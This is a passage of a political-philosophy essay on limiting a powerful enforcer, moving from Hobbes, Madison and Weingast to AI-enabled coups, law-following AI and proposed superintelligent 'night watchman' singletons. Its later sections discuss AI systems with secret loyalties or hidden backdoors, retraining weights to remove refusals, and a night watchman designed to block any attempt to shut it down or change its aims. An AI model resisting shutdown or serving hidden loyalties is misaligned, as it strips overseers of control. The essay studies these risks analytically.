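Sceptics who agree that no strong enforcer stays minimal can still disagree about whether to have one. Hobbes would accept an enforcer with unlimited power. He writes that people may imagine many evils coming from such power, but that without it they get perpetual war, which is much worse. Advocates of ground rules who accepted this argument would keep the ban on conquest, but everything else would depend on the sovereign's goodwill.

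Anarchists would refuse to create the enforcer. Rothbard preferred competing protection firms, and de Jasay holds that people never need a state to make binding agreements. If they did, he argues, they could never have created a state by agreement. This argument challenges social contract theories, but it doesn't apply to a state that began in conquest or was otherwise set up without agreement.

Kukathas argues for anarchy against Nozick, but *The Liberal Archipelago* leaves room for a central authority as long as it is weak. *Two Constructions of Libertarianism* contrasts a Federation of Liberty, whose communities live by their own standards, with a Union of Liberty, which holds them all to a single standard. J. C. Lester, in *A Critical Commentary on Kukathas’s “Two Constructions of Libertarianism”*, objects that the Federation is not libertarian, even on a basic understanding of liberty.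 A centre too weak to threaten the communities may also be too weak to free someone whom a community is holding against her will, or to stop the strongest community from conquering the rest. Anyone who prefers a weak centre has to accept that some violations of the ground rules will succeed.

### Hampton's reply

The philosopher Jean Hampton, in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), tried to avoid the regress by arguing that a ruler's power depends on the people he rules. He has little strength of his own. He has power because most people obey him and some of them, such as guards and tax collectors, punish the rest for disobeying. If they all stop, he loses his power without a greater power having to defeat him. Hampton described this arrangement as a convention that empowers the ruler. He wants it to survive, so he has a reason to rule in ways that benefit people, who can depose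 him much as an employer dismisses an agent. She thought people in modern democracies already oversee their rulers this way.

De Jasay objects to the reply by asking how people can hand their power to a ruler and also keep it in order to take it back. This seems unfair to Hampton, because people don't hand over their obedience once and for all, and a guard who obeyed yesterday can refuse today. De Jasay is more persuasive when he says that voters depose a government and not the state, so the next government inherits the same powers. He also notes that Hampton's people submit one by one but have to depose the ruler together. Suppose each of a thousand guards would refuse an unlawful order only after three hundred others had. Nobody would refuse first, so they would all carry out an order they would rather refuse.

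A story in de Jasay's notes suggests when Hampton's reply works best. An American passenger on a Yangtze barge protests when an overseer whips the workmen hauling it upstream, and learns that the workmen themselves hired him to prevent shirking. The arrangement is safe for them because the overseer is no stronger than any one of them, and because he can't join with some of them to exploit the others, since moving the barge takes the whole team. De Jasay thinks neither condition holds for a state. A society still produces something when some of its members shirk or suffer, so a ruler can reward one part of it at the expense of another, and needs the loyalty only of those who do the enforcing.

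Hampton's reply therefore depends on the enforcer working through people, enough of whom would refuse to obey when it oversteps. UniGov might meet this condition if its sailors and inspectors came from all the islands and went home on leave. It would be less likely to if they came from one favoured island, since the other islands could then withdraw their cooperation without stopping the fleet. If machines did the patrolling and punishing, there would be no guards to refuse. The communities could still withhold money or materials while the enforcer needed them. After that, they could stop it only by overpowering it, which would require the greater power Hobbes described.

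## Madison's divided enforcer and the power of communities to resist it

Hobbes thought that only a greater power could limit a ruler. James Madison proposed using several powers instead, none of them greatest in everything, each with reasons to defend its authority against the others. He set out the plan in *The Federalist*, the newspaper essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the proposed United States Constitution. The thirteen states already had their own laws and militias. The Constitution would put them under a central government that could tax, raise armies and stop them from fighting one another, and opponents feared that it would absorb the states.

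Madison divides the enforcer internally, so that its branches obstruct one another. He also leaves the states strong enough to resist it together.

### Rival branches inside the enforcer

In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison concedes that a constitution can't keep the branches of government apart just by listing their powers. Officials also need legal means of defending their branch, such as a veto, and a personal interest in using them, so "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Madison also argues that the members of each branch should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others, and should not depend on the other branches for their pay. Judges are a partial exception because other officials appoint them, but judges with permanent tenure soon stop feeling dependent on the people who appointed them.

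The branches can't all be equally strong. In a republic the legislature predominates, so Madison splits it into two houses, each elected differently. The executive is weaker and needs strengthening, but Madison doubts that an absolute veto is the right way to do it, since a president might be too timid to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in extraordinary ones.

UniGov could copy much of this. One body would rule on whether an island had broken the ban on war, another would command the fleet, and a third would vote the money, so that no single body could start a war. De Jasay's objection still applies, because this divides UniGov's functions without dividing its armed force. If every captain obeys the same admiral, the other two bodies depend on his good behaviour. The branches might also all want a larger enforcer, since it could mean more cases for the judges, more money for the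 legislators and more ships for the admiral. They would then disagree only about how to divide the gains. Madison calls the internal checks "auxiliary precautions" and says that the main control on a government is its dependence on the people.

In the same essay, Madison considers how to protect a minority from the majority. One method is to set up a ruler independent of society, such as a hereditary monarch. Madison thinks this precarious, because such a ruler may side with the majority or turn against everybody. His warning applies to Alexander's wizard, and it would apply to a machine enforcer that answered to no one. Madison prefers a society with so many interests and sects that an unjust majority would rarely form. He predicts that if Rhode Island were left to itself, its factions would rule so oppressively that they would soon ask for an independent ruler themselves.

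Madison's argument partly answers de Jasay's story of Peter and Paul, in which a coalition gradually votes itself the property of the rich, but it works better against persecution than against redistribution. A hundred sects will struggle to agree on which religion to suppress, but they can agree to divide up rich people's money even if they agree on nothing else.

### States strong enough to resist

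Madison's second check answers de Jasay's point about armed force more directly, because it leaves most of the force with the states. In *The Federalist 45* (1788), Madison describes the federal powers as "few and defined" and concerned mainly with war, peace, negotiation and foreign trade. The states keep power over whatever ordinarily concerns people's lives, liberties and property.

Madison expects the states to win most contests with the centre. State legislatures would elect the Senate and have a large part in choosing the president, while the federal government would appoint no state officials. The states would also employ far more people. In any district with a federal tax collector, he counts thirty, forty or more state officers whose influence would favour the state. He expects the federal government to rely on state officers to collect most of its internal taxes. He also reads the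 history of the ancient leagues and feudalism as showing that the members usually took power from the centre.

In *The Federalist 46* (1788), Madison describes how the states would resist the federal government. People would first refuse to cooperate with federal officers. The governor would make his displeasure known, and the legislature would find legal means of obstruction. If several neighbouring states did this at once, the federal government would hardly want to continue. A serious attempt to seize the states' authority would alarm all of them, and they would correspond, plan together and finally fight, as they had fought Britain.

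Madison then grants his opponents the worst case, a federal government with the largest army the country can support and the army's complete loyalty. By the best estimate he knows, no country can keep more than a hundredth of its people in a standing army, or one in twenty-five of those able to bear arms. For the United States, with about three million people, that would be at most 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers. A militia of nearly half a million, under officers chosen from among themselves, would oppose them, with about seventeen to twenty militiamen for every soldier.

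Trained soldiers fight better than militiamen, so comparing these figures requires a conversion rate. Suppose the largest state has a fifth of the militia, or 100,000 men. An army of 30,000 can beat that state if each soldier is worth more than about 3.3 militiamen. To beat all the states together, the army would need each soldier to be worth about 16.7. Between those two rates, the army (*e*) can stop any one state (*v*) from attacking its neighbours, but the states together (*r*) can still stop the army, so *r* > *e* > *v*. Below the lower rate, the army would need other states' militias to discipline the largest state, and so could enforce only the rules that enough states cared to defend.

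The army would also take years to build. Madison finds it absurd that throughout that time the people would keep electing traitors, and the states would keep supplying money and men while they watched the danger grow. He concludes that a federal government that depends on the people will not plot against them, and that one that doesn't will lack their confidence and the states will defeat it. The second claim assumes that a government without public confidence is weak, which was a fairly safe assumption in 1788 because an army consisted of members of the public.

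### Brutus and the open-ended clauses

Brutus, in *Brutus, no. 1* (1787), had argued three months earlier that the federal government could absorb the states without a battle. He pointed to the text of the Constitution, which lets Congress make all laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its powers and makes federal law supreme over state constitutions and laws. Congress may also tax for the common defence and general welfare, and it alone decides what these require, so Brutus concluded that the power to tax has no real limit.

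He next considers how the states would raise money. The Constitution bars them from issuing paper money, and from taxing imports or exports without the consent of Congress. They are left with direct taxes, which never raise much, and the federal government may tax the same people. As it takes more, the states can no longer pay for their own governments, and their powers pass to the federal government. He also asks whether Congress might repeal a state's tax because it interferes with a federal one. Federal courts, whose judges have fixed salaries and don't depend on the states, would draw cases and prestige away from the state courts.

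Brutus argues that Congress will use its lawful powers to take away the states' remaining ones, though he doesn't claim that the Constitution authorises anybody to abolish the states. He reasons that the states' powers will be "a clog upon the wheels" of the federal government, so it will want to remove them, and that everyone who holds power tries to increase it.

His argument weakens Madison's calculation more than a larger army would. The powers he lists include organising, arming and disciplining the militia, so the half-million men who are supposed to resist the centre would train under rules the centre wrote, with weapons it had a say in. A state that had lost its revenue could not keep them in the field for long either. Madison would reply that the states appoint the militia's officers, and that only a blindly submissive people would let such a series of measures pass unopposed. But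 each measure might look like a modest, sensible reading of a clause, and people seldom take up arms over a measure that looks reasonable.

Federal power later grew far beyond what Madison had led his readers to expect, although the states survived. Brutus's lesson for someone drafting ground rules is to look hardest at the clauses about means. A UniGov that may do "whatever is necessary to guarantee exit" can use that short clause to justify broad powers, including the power to make classes compulsory.

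### A line that everyone can see

Madison also assumes that the states will act together. He thinks an attack on one will be a "signal of general alarm" and every government will take up the cause. The political scientist Barry Weingast thought such joint action needed explaining. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) models the protection of rights as a problem of coordination among citizens.

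The model has a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler needs the support of at least one group to stay in power. He can respect both groups' rights or violate those of one, and each group then decides whether to resist. A group loses something by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both groups take part.

Suppose, for illustration, that the victim of a violation loses 3 and each group that resists loses 1. The ruler seizes something from A. If A resists alone, it fails and loses 4 instead of 3, so it gives in unless it expects help. B has lost nothing and would lose 1 by helping, so it stays out, A gives in, and the ruler keeps what he took. He can make his position safer by giving B a share. He may go on like this indefinitely, even though the two groups together are strong enough to stop him at any time.

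The outcome can change when the groups expect to deal with the same ruler for years. Suppose A will never help B again if B fails to help now, and that the ruler would then pick one of them to rob each year with equal chance. If B doesn't help, it saves 1 today but loses an average of 1.5 in each later year. If B cares enough about those years, it helps A resist. The ruler foresees this and leaves both groups alone. Weingast calls such a limit self-enforcing because officials keep to it out of their own interest.

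A group will help only if it recognises a violation and expects the other group to recognise it too, which is why a clear limit matters so much. If UniGov may keep "no more ships than it reasonably needs", some islands will see its fiftieth new ship as an outrage and others will see it as prudent, so none will act because none can rely on the rest. If the charter sets the limit at two hundred ships, every island can recognise the two hundred and first as a violation, and knows that the others can too. The exact number matters less than that everyone has the same one in mind. The drawback of a sharp limit is that a real emergency might call for more ships, and an enforcer that can plausibly claim an emergency is in a good position to ask for a vaguer rule.

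Weingast applied the model to England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s, the crown moved against the Whigs, and the Tories, the other main political party, largely allowed it. James II then turned on the Tories as well, and in 1688 leaders of both parties joined to remove him. The settlement that followed declared what a monarch may not do, which gave both parties the same list of violations to watch for.

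The model also shows where Madison was too optimistic. The groups in it are rarely alike, and Weingast stresses that their differences are difficult to resolve without some central device. If the ruler only ever robs A, because A is poor or follows an unpopular religion, then B has no future losses to fear and no selfish reason to help. An enforcer could break the charter for a long time on the islands that nobody else likes. Ground rules would be safer if the communities treated a breach against the most disliked member as a breach against all, but getting people to do that is much harder than writing it in a charter.

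### How strong to make the centre

Weingast next asked how much power the members should hand over. *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, his 1997 draft with Rui de Figueiredo, describes two dilemmas that every federation faces: what stops the centre from overwhelming its members, and what stops the members from shirking their share of the common work. A remedy for one usually makes the other worse. The more power the centre has to do its job, the better able it is to encroach on the members.

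Proposals for ground rules include a person's right to leave her community, but tend to cover less fully whether a community may leave the enforcer. In the draft's model, the centre takes more for itself as leaving becomes harder for the members, and it takes more from some members than from others. The draft also assumes that a centre which provides more is harder to leave. An enforcer of the ban on conquest could hardly let communities opt out of the ban, so by this reasoning it would be in a strong position to take too much from them.

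Some groups could do without a centre. De Figueiredo and Weingast take over a model by Jonathan Bendor and Dilip Mookherjee, in which *n* states each decide, again and again, whether to pay 1 towards a common project. Every 1 paid produces benefits worth θ, which all the states share equally. Since θ is greater than 1, they do best if everybody pays. But θ/*n* is less than 1, so each state gets back less than it puts in and would rather leave the paying to others. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a state gives to the next round compared with this one. If everyone stops paying for good as soon as anyone shirks, cooperation can last only in groups no larger than

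*n*\* = θ(1 − δ) / (1 − δθ),

as long as δθ is below 1. With θ at 1.5, the largest group has three members when δ is 0.5, six when it is 0.6 and twenty-one when it is 0.65. Once δ reaches two thirds, there is no upper limit. Small changes in how much communities care about the future can thus decide whether they need a central enforcer. The model assumes that everybody can see who has paid, and cooperation gets harder when they can't.

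Resisting the enforcer is also a common project, and each community would prefer that the others do the fighting. Madison wants many groups because they make an unjust majority harder to assemble, but they may also make it harder to assemble a just coalition against the enforcer. His states ease this problem, since thirteen governments can correspond and plan in a way that three million individuals cannot. A settlement with thousands of small communities would probably need leagues or regional councils between them and the enforcer.

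### When a few people can kill many

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney calls Madison's kind of order a negarchy, an arrangement of mutual restraints that keeps its members out of both anarchy and hierarchy. His main example is the American union from its founding to the Civil War, when a weak centre bound the states together and much of the armed force stayed in local hands. On this view, Hobbes offered a false choice between a war of all against all and a ruler whom nobody can restrain.

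Deudney also argues that the right arrangement depends on the available weapons. As people become able to do each other more damage from farther away, anarchy becomes more dangerous and they need to unite over a larger area. Muskets suited Madison's arrangement because destructive power depended on numbers, and the states had more people on their side. An armed population could resist an army, but no small group within it could threaten the whole country, since a man with a musket could threaten a few neighbours at most.

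That changes when small groups can get weapons that kill on a large scale, the situation Deudney considers in "Omniviolence, Arms Control, and Limited Government" (2010). A government that must stop every such group has reason to watch everyone, so limited government becomes harder to maintain even if officials mean well. Deudney looks to arms control to ease this problem, because governments that tightly control the few materials and facilities needed for the worst weapons have less need to control people.

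The remedy works best for weapons like nuclear bombs, which require rare materials and large plants. It is less promising for weapons that a small team could make from ordinary supplies or copy as a file. In those cases, arming the communities against the enforcer also raises *v*, because the weapons that let an island resist UniGov would also let it attack its neighbours. Madison didn't face this trade-off, because the states could hold half a million muskets without any one state being able to quickly destroy the rest.

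### Machines in place of soldiers and clerks

Madison starts with the number of people a country can spare for its army. Soldiers don't grow food, so other people have to feed them, which keeps the army small relative to the population. Machines don't have this limit. If each of his 30,000 soldiers controlled twenty armed drones, and each drone were a match for one militiaman, the drones alone would outnumber the militia by 100,000. The army's size would instead be limited by factories, chips and electricity, and an enforcer that controlled these would need few recruits.

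It would need fewer willing officials too. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, and that AI able to replace soldiers and civil servants could end this dependence. They describe three dangers. An institution's leaders could deploy AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone. A small group could keep the most powerful capabilities, such as AI for strategy or cyberattack, to itself.

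Each of these removes something Madison relied on. An AI system loyal to one person will not refuse to cooperate the way he expected citizens and local officers to. With secret loyalties, there is no growing army for voters to notice over several elections. Whoever has exclusive access to the strongest AI faces no comparable power. An unlawful order to a thousand human guards will usually meet some refusals because each guard has their own conscience, but a thousand copies of one model are likely to respond in much the same way. Whoever trains the model therefore in effect decides for all of them.

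But if copies tend to agree, it might also be possible to make all of them refuse. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), propose designing AI agents to obey the law even when the people they work for tell them not to. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and will break the law for them. They argue that the law could place duties directly on AI agents without treating them as legal persons, and that requiring agents to obey the law matters most where they exercise government power. A police force of law-following agents would be harder to turn against the public than one of henchmen, and perhaps harder than one of human officers, whom a ruler can frighten or bribe.

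The proposal protects much better against an enforcer that breaks the law than against one that changes the law or reads it the way Brutus described. If UniGov's assembly properly enacts a rule that lets inspectors open private letters, a law-following inspector will open them. Somebody also has to decide what the law requires when the text is unclear. If UniGov's own courts decide, the agents will defer to one branch of the body they are supposed to restrain. Madison would presumably want those courts to be independent of the officials who deploy the agents.

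Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, has gone a little beyond legality. In the constitution it published in January 2026 to describe how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It gives much the same reason as Davidson and colleagues, that such attempts have traditionally needed many people's cooperation, and it asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands". To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether somebody is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

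The clause is an attempt to recreate Hampton's check, in which a ruler depends on people who might refuse. It covers some abuses that the law permits. But its terms are vague, and reasonable people will disagree over whether a given transfer of power is fair. A ruler could exploit that disagreement, as in Weingast's model. The constitution also applies to Anthropic's general-access models and allows for specialised ones that don't fit it, and a military enforcer might well want a specialised model. Anyone with the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour) could try to train it to stop refusing. Testing is also needed to find out whether models reliably follow such instructions in the first place.

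A reply closer to Madison is that communities could keep machine forces, computing power and capable models of their own, so that automation strengthened both sides. Davidson and colleagues propose something similar on a smaller scale, with several parties sharing access to the most dangerous capabilities. This would raise *r* again, but it would also raise *v* wherever the capabilities worked as well for attack as for defence, so the reply depends on the military balance that Deudney asked about.

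### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense

A dispute in the United States in 2026 tested whether a supplier can limit what a government does with AI. Anthropic had a contract with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million, under terms that barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission to use the model for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would discourage other contractors from dealing with it.

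Anthropic sued, and on 26 March 2026 Rita Lin, a federal district judge in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction against the government's measures. She found that Anthropic was likely to show that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for stating its position in public. The injunction did not require the department to buy or use Claude. Anthropic had also challenged a designation under a separate statute in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April that court declined to suspend the designation while the case continued, so it remained in force.

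Law-following AI would not have resisted the department's demand, because the department asked only for lawful uses. Anthropic objected that the law might permit uses it considered dangerous. Its own limits went further than the law, but they bound the department only for as long as the department wanted Anthropic as a supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the President's order. It said that the agreement contained similar limits, but a government that can choose among several suppliers can look for the one that imposes the fewest. Suppliers could maintain common limits only if they solved the problem facing Weingast's two groups, in which each gains by staying out of the other's quarrel.

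The government also had a serious argument. Voters choose a president and can remove him, while nobody elected Anthropic, and a company that can switch off part of an army's equipment has a power over the state that Madison would have wanted somebody to check. A single indispensable supplier with none of a government's limits might be worse than a government. In March, a much older restraint than anything in its contract protected Anthropic. A judge with permanent tenure, whom the President could not dismiss, ruled against the executive, and the ruling had force because officials still expected to obey courts.

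## Bostrom's minimal singleton, a machine enforcer with no drive to expand

Madison designed his checks for an enforcer that would take more power if it could. Bostrom questions whether every enforcer would do so. He accepts an enforcer that nobody can stop but rejects step 4, because a machine's makers might be able to choose its goals.

### What a singleton is

By Bostrom's definition, a singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its territory, including taxes and the allocation of land. It is therefore stronger than any coalition that might break the rules or resist it. UniGov would be a singleton only if all the islands together could not defeat it.

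Bostrom defines a singleton by its capacity and leaves its mandate open. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could each be one. He also includes a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else, provided it coordinates behaviour worldwide.

Bostrom thinks people might hardly notice a machine singleton in their daily lives. It could guarantee security, perform a few other minimal tasks of government, and leave people to pursue very different goals. In the same passage, he replies to step 4. Large human bureaucracies tend to be rigid and inefficient, to micromanage and to expand their own powers, but he thinks it would be a mistake to assume that every singleton must share these traits, though some would.

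Bostrom had given the reason in an earlier paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he argued that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. People rarely make willing slaves, but a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its highest goal and feel no wish to rebel. A machine has whatever goals its makers manage to give it, so it need not have the ambition for a larger department that a human official might bring to the job.

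Bostrom describes a minimal singleton most exactly in a later book, *Superintelligence* (2014). He writes that a singleton could set very strict limits on its own use of power, for instance by "punctiliously confining itself" to making sure that others respect certain treaty rules or libertarian principles. It would have to confine itself because nobody else could. Bostrom claims only that such a singleton is possible. That refutes step 4 as a claim about every unstoppable power, but it doesn't help a founder tell whether a particular machine is one of the exceptions.

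### What happens if the singleton goes bad

Bostrom acknowledges that if a singleton turns bad, a whole civilisation turns bad with it. States can turn bad too, but outside pressures limit the damage they do. A singleton would escape those pressures because it has no competitors or neighbours. When a state adopts a ruinous economic system, its competitors overtake it, other states may intervene, some of its people leave, inventions arrive from abroad, and more successful neighbours give reformers something to copy.

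He suggests that a good singleton might reduce this hazard by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it. A settlement of many communities under ground rules would keep that variety. If one island ruined its economy, its people could move to a neighbouring island or copy what its neighbours do. The variety would help much less if UniGov itself went bad, because every island would be under UniGov and a free flight would only take people to another part of its territory.

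Bostrom still sees a case for a good singleton, because it could prevent arms races and other contests that independent powers may be unable to stop. He also thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually. If he is right, refusing to design one would not prevent it, and might leave the design to somebody less careful.

### The Sysop, the AI Nanny and Dalrymple's hypothesis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had sketched such a machine around 2001. He called it the Sysop, after the system operator who runs a computer network. It would be a friendly superintelligence that controlled the physical world much as an operating system controls a computer. People could do as they liked unless they tried to violate someone's rights, which the Sysop would prevent. That would remove the need for police and prisons, but only because the enforcer would be involved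 in everything.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought Yudkowsky's plans for a vastly superhuman AI that stays friendly while rewriting itself were far beyond foreseeable science. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) instead proposed a machine only somewhat more intelligent than humans, which would keep dangerous technology under control while people worked out what future they wanted. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and command a huge force of robots.

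Goertzel meant the machine to be a temporary nanny, so he gave it a duty to hand over control of the world within 200 years. He also gave it strong inhibitions against changing its own goals and against doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance. When critics objected that power corrupts, he replied, much as Bostrom had, that the saying describes human psychology, not intelligent systems in general.

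The AI Nanny would do much more than a night watchman, though. Its goals include helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would have to give up power after 200 years, but to a more intelligent AI that would be even harder to stop. This duty is also hard to reconcile with its goal of preventing any technology that threatens its ability to do its job. An AI intelligent enough to replace the Nanny would be such a technology, so the Nanny would have to recognise which one it was supposed to let through.

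The researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple was more concerned with whether anyone could write down a narrow mandate. In 2022 he proposed what he calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions), which holds that people may be able to specify the absence of a catastrophe even though nobody can fully specify a good future. He points out that you don't need to understand music to be confident that your hearing is safe while the sound stays below 80 decibels.

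More formally, suppose an AI has a model of the world that predicts how events could unfold. It scores each possible course of events on a list of features that people can understand. No score can be above zero, and lower scores are worse. The hypothesis is that there is some such list for which keeping every score near zero is feasible and is enough for people to be reasonably confident that humanity survives.

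Dalrymple hopes to build the list from boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and everything outside it. This would give the AI a much narrower job than the AI Nanny's. It would prevent violence and infection because they cross the body's boundary, but it would probably have to leave cancer alone, however many people it could save, because cancer grows inside the body.

Dalrymple's scheme may still permit more intrusion than Nozick's side constraints, which limit only what the enforcer does. Dalrymple's scores apply to the whole course of events, so an AI that has to keep them near zero must also prevent violations by everyone else. Unless the list also protected privacy, the AI could justify searching every house. Dalrymple is optimistic about finding a list that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until somebody finds a better solution, but a permanent enforcer would need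 one that still worked after centuries of unforeseen inventions.

### A night watchman created by treaty

Dalrymple and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler were also considering something very like a night-watchman AI in 2022. An alignment researcher later arrived at the idea independently and developed it in a LessWrong post, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The post describes a scenario in which the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence and expect to succeed within a year or two. Researchers have more or less learned to make AI systems do what their makers intend, but a country about to lose the race might still prefer a nuclear war to a rival with overwhelming power.

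Bostrom proposes that the leading powers jointly build one superintelligence to keep the peace. It would prevent invasions and catastrophes such as engineered pandemics, and leave ordinary murders to national police. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, it would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone.

The powers would first negotiate a specification of what the night watchman must and must not do, settling foreseeable disputes by bargaining. For example, China might refuse to sign without an exception for Taiwan, and the author would reluctantly consider granting one. The author cites the precedent of the United States Constitution, whose framers compromised over the slave trade because the states wanted a union so much. But enslaved people had no say in that compromise, and Taiwan might have no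 say in this one. A ban on conquest that exempts a great power's chosen target would also fail to protect the community that most needs it.

Each power would then have to verify that the builders had trained the AI on the agreed text and had not hidden a backdoor in it. The author would settle for about half that much trust. If even that is too much to ask, the United States and China could each build a night watchman. The Chinese one would oversee America and its allies, and the American one would oversee everyone else. The author leaves open who would settle disagreements between the two.

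The night watchman is supposed to improve itself, or build stronger successors, so that other countries can safely have more powerful AI too. The powers would therefore have to verify each new version as well as the first, and each would probably be harder for them to understand than the last.

For cases the specification does not settle, the author suggests something like a court, made up of humans, AI systems, or humans with AI advisers. The night watchman could also simulate a panel of people and do whatever they would agree on, or work out a fair bargain among the powers, weighted by their strength. Changing its duties or retiring it would take a consensus of the world's major powers. The author would not name today's powers in this rule, since the United States and China may not matter much in a hundred years. Without that consensus, the night watchman would block any attempt to shut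 it down or change its aims.

A commenter on the post raised a problem with the ban on war itself. A country's bargaining power depends on what will happen if talks fail, and at present the last resort is war. Suppose two countries both want an asteroid worth 100. If they fought, country A would have a 70% chance of winning and each side would lose 20, so A can expect 50 from a war and B can expect 10. A settlement saves them a combined 40, and if they split that evenly, A gets 70 and B gets 30.

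Now the night watchman bans war. If neither country may use the asteroid until they agree, both get nothing when talks fail, and an even split gives each of them 50. If whoever arrives first may keep it, and A is already there, A gets all 100. The ban on war can't be neutral about who gets what, because some other rule has to apply when talks fail. The commenter suggests that existing property rights could probably serve as that rule on Earth. But nobody yet has rights to most of space, so the founders would have to settle at an early stage questions that the author hopes to leave to a wiser generation. Any power that expects to do worse under the new rule than without a night watchman has a reason not to sign.

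### A nightwatchman on every probe

Over long enough distances, even a superintelligence cannot police everyone from one place. If an aggressor conquered a distant galaxy, its neighbours might not learn of it for millions of years. A colony that destroyed everything around it would leave nobody to punish it. This might be possible if physics allows vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would wipe out all matter in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines a proposal for local enforcement that the AI Futures Project had mentioned in passing.

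Every probe leaving the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent nightwatchman. In the colony the probe founds, the nightwatchman would keep a "decisive strategic advantage", which amounts to permanent local dominance. It would monitor heavy industry and audit the use of computing power. Any new superintelligence would have to be aligned with the nightwatchman or unable to interfere with it, and no probe could leave for another star without a copy of the nightwatchman on board. The colonists could otherwise govern themselves as they wished.

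No central government would command these machines, but they would all enforce the same code, so together they would arguably be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense. Nightwatchmen would accept updates to the code from legitimate authorities, for example after a universal vote to ban something, or when somebody discovers a new way to destroy the universe. Forethought recognises that a code that is too hard to change would lock in its authors' mistakes, but that rogue actors could rewrite one that is too easy to change.

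Distance makes the dilemma worse. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so collecting its inhabitants' votes and sending back the result would take about five million years. By then, the authority that called the vote might have been conquered or changed beyond recognition. Each nightwatchman would have to judge for itself whether the message was legitimate, and no one in its colony could overrule it.

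Forethought also worries that a single bug could affect every colony at once, and suggests using several very different designs. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a serious hidden flaw. If all the probes carry the same design, there is a 1% chance that every nightwatchman is flawed. With ten independent designs, the chance that all are flawed is negligible, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to nearly 10%. Ten designs would therefore be safer if the danger is a nightwatchman that oppresses its own colony, but not if one lapse anywhere could destroy everybody, in which case a single design would be safer.

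The nightwatchmen could eventually switch themselves off. Once ships have settled every star they can reach and the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another, a disaster in one galaxy could no longer spread to others. Forethought notes that most of the people who ever live might live after that point, without this surveillance. It concedes that nobody would be left to stop a colony from creating suffering on an enormous scale. The colonists would also have to rely on the nightwatchman to switch itself off, since it would have spent millions of years making sure they could not switch it off themselves.

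Forethought shares much of Coyne's worry about the tools of protection and would not trust any present government with such power. It expects that people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with a precisely specified remit. If strong guarantees of a narrow remit prove impossible, Forethought "would probably oppose" such a power. It wants something close to proof that the singleton would not expand its powers, which is a much higher standard than Bostrom's argument, in reply to step 4, that a singleton need not do so.

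### Growth without ambition

Even if the builders succeed in making a night-watchman AI with no wish for power, its tasks could still multiply, because the people entitled to amend its mandate may want them to. An AI that accepts lawful amendments will accept the ones that enlarge its job. Requiring a consensus of the major powers stops them from turning the AI on one another, but they might all be glad to have it suppress separatists, which a human army might hesitate to do. De Jasay's argument about Peter and Paul already assumed a government with no will of its own, so it applies directly to an AI without ambition.

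The night watchman's mandate could also grow through interpretation. One commenter on the LessWrong post asked what it should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people, or if a state began killing an ethnic group that then tried to secede. Somebody has to answer such questions, and each answer could unintentionally extend the mandate a little. If the night watchman answers by simulating a panel, it is in effect judging its own case, since it also decides how to run the simulation. Another commenter doubted that its judgements would be neutral, citing evidence that training a model on a narrow behaviour can change its values much more widely.

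Another commenter asked what a superintelligence would add to what people can already do. Countries could commit today to punishing an aggressor, and they could find human judges with little at stake, but powerful states have rarely deferred to such judges. It wasn't obvious to the commenter that even a perfectly aligned AI would be more impartial than the best human judges. Advocates can reply that a night watchman, once running, would not need deference because it could enforce its own rulings. That seems right, but the great powers would still have to agree to create it, and a state that won't submit to human judges has even more reason to avoid a judge that could force it to comply.

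The commenters were more hopeful about inspections. A human who searches a laboratory for biological weapons will remember whatever else she sees, but an AI inspector could have its memory erased after each search, leaving only a report on weapons. This would partly answer Coyne's worry that people trained to protect the public become skilled at controlling it. Another commenter replied that people would have little reason to believe the searches were only for weapons, and that once people accepted the searches, governments would be tempted to look for other things.

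New threats could also widen the mandate, as Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) illustrates. In it, he says a singleton could be "a rather minimalist structure" that need not forbid experiments, because it could still step in later if something went badly wrong. But under the paper's main argument, it would have a great deal to do. Bostrom fears that minds without leisure, and perhaps without consciousness, would be more productive than minds like ours and would gradually replace them. They could do so without breaking any ground rules. If two communities start equally rich and one grows by 1% a year while the other doesn't grow, the first will own over 99% of their combined wealth after 500 years.

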